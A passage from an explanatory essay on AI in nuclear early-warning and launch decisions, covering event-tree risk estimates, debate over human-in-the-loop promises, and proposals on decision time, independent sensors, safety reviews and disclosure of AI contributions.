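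This approach comes from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a large amount of radioactive material. Engineers estimate the chance by drawing an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. They then multiply the chances that each safeguard fails to get the chance of an accident.

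A warning system could have an event tree too. Suppose, with invented figures, that software reports a nonexistent attack once a year. Automatic checks miss one such error in 1,000, officers miss one in 100 of those that get past the checks, and a leader who receives a false warning orders a launch one time in 100. The chance of an accidental launch in a year is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

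This equals the limit Saltini and Pan suggest. If the officers come to trust the software and miss one error in three, the chance rises to 1 in 300,000, about 33 times the limit. In both cases, the same people are in the loop and the government has kept its promise.

The real figures are hard to find. As with automatic landing, counting accidents would not be enough, because a nuclear state would need 30 million years without a mistaken launch to be 95 per cent confident that it had met Saltini and Pan's limit. It would have to estimate how often each safeguard fails, and nobody can measure how often a frightened president would believe a false warning. Multiplying these rates also works only if each one is the chance that a safeguard fails when the earlier ones already have. An error convincing enough to pass the automatic checks might also be unusually likely to fool the officers.

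Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures. They argue that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because governments would learn that they could not show their systems to be safe. This is probably the best argument for their proposal. It applies equally to systems without AI, since the present arrangements might not meet the limit either. That possibility gives governments a strong reason to keep any such estimate secret. Outsiders would then be unable to check whether the limit was met, just as they cannot check the promises it would replace.

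Shanahan defends the promises, although he shares many of the critics' worries. He believes humans must remain responsible for the decision to launch, because machines lack the moral judgement and understanding of context it requires. He calls the agreement between Biden and Xi an important beginning. He considers automatic launch the gravest risk, but also one that is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. He is more concerned that agreement on this point will distract leaders from the subtler ways AI can mislead them.

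The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A rule that requires a human decision can keep launch authority with a person and make somebody answerable for it. If states keep to it, the rule also excludes an automatic launcher, whose mistakes nobody could stop. It cannot make the person attentive, well informed or sceptical, and governments mislead the public if they present it as protection against bad information. On that point, Saltini and Pan are fair to call promises without a safety limit "an illusion of safety". But abandoning the promises for that reason would be a mistake, because it would alarm a state's rivals even if the state changed nothing else.

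### Making the decision more than a formality

Most of the practical proposals try to give the person in the loop what they need to make a decision, starting with time. Su and colleagues describe how little time a leader can have. During the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can deliberate in that time, so a leader would have to either accept or ignore whatever the software reported.

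A state can give its leaders more time by deciding not to launch on warning. Su and colleagues suggest that governments' shared fear of acting on a faulty AI warning could create an opening for talks on such a decision. They also report that states seem more committed to launch-on-warning postures than before, and that some experts think India is building the means to adopt one. Schwartz and Horowitz have argued that better protection for the weapons would make waiting easier.

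Independent sensors help only if their evidence reaches people by separate routes. Saltini and Pan want to keep reactor engineers' practice of layering safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. If one program merges data from satellites and radars, a fault in that program can defeat both, however different the sensors are. One remedy would be to ensure that officers can always contact each sensor site directly, as they did during the 1979 false alarm, and to have them practise this.

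Governments could also examine their existing systems for hidden faults. The United States began an independent "fail-safe" review of its nuclear safeguards in 2022. Su and colleagues recommend that any future review cover failures of AI models and tampering with their data. They also want regulators to set stricter standards for AI near nuclear weapons than elsewhere, following the European Union's AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on riskier uses. Reviewers could do much of this in secret, so it does not require agreement between rivals.

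The most contested proposals would limit which nuclear tasks AI may contribute to. Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting is the strictest to reach Congress recently. Shanahan would allow more, but he wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports a nuclear option. This would be difficult to enforce, since an analyst may reuse a summary without knowing that AI wrote it. Shanahan therefore wants officials to trace AI's contributions before a crisis, when there is still time to ask how a conclusion was reached. Disclosure would give a president's advisers a reason to request a second assessment from people who had worked from the original evidence, though it would not show whether the first was right.
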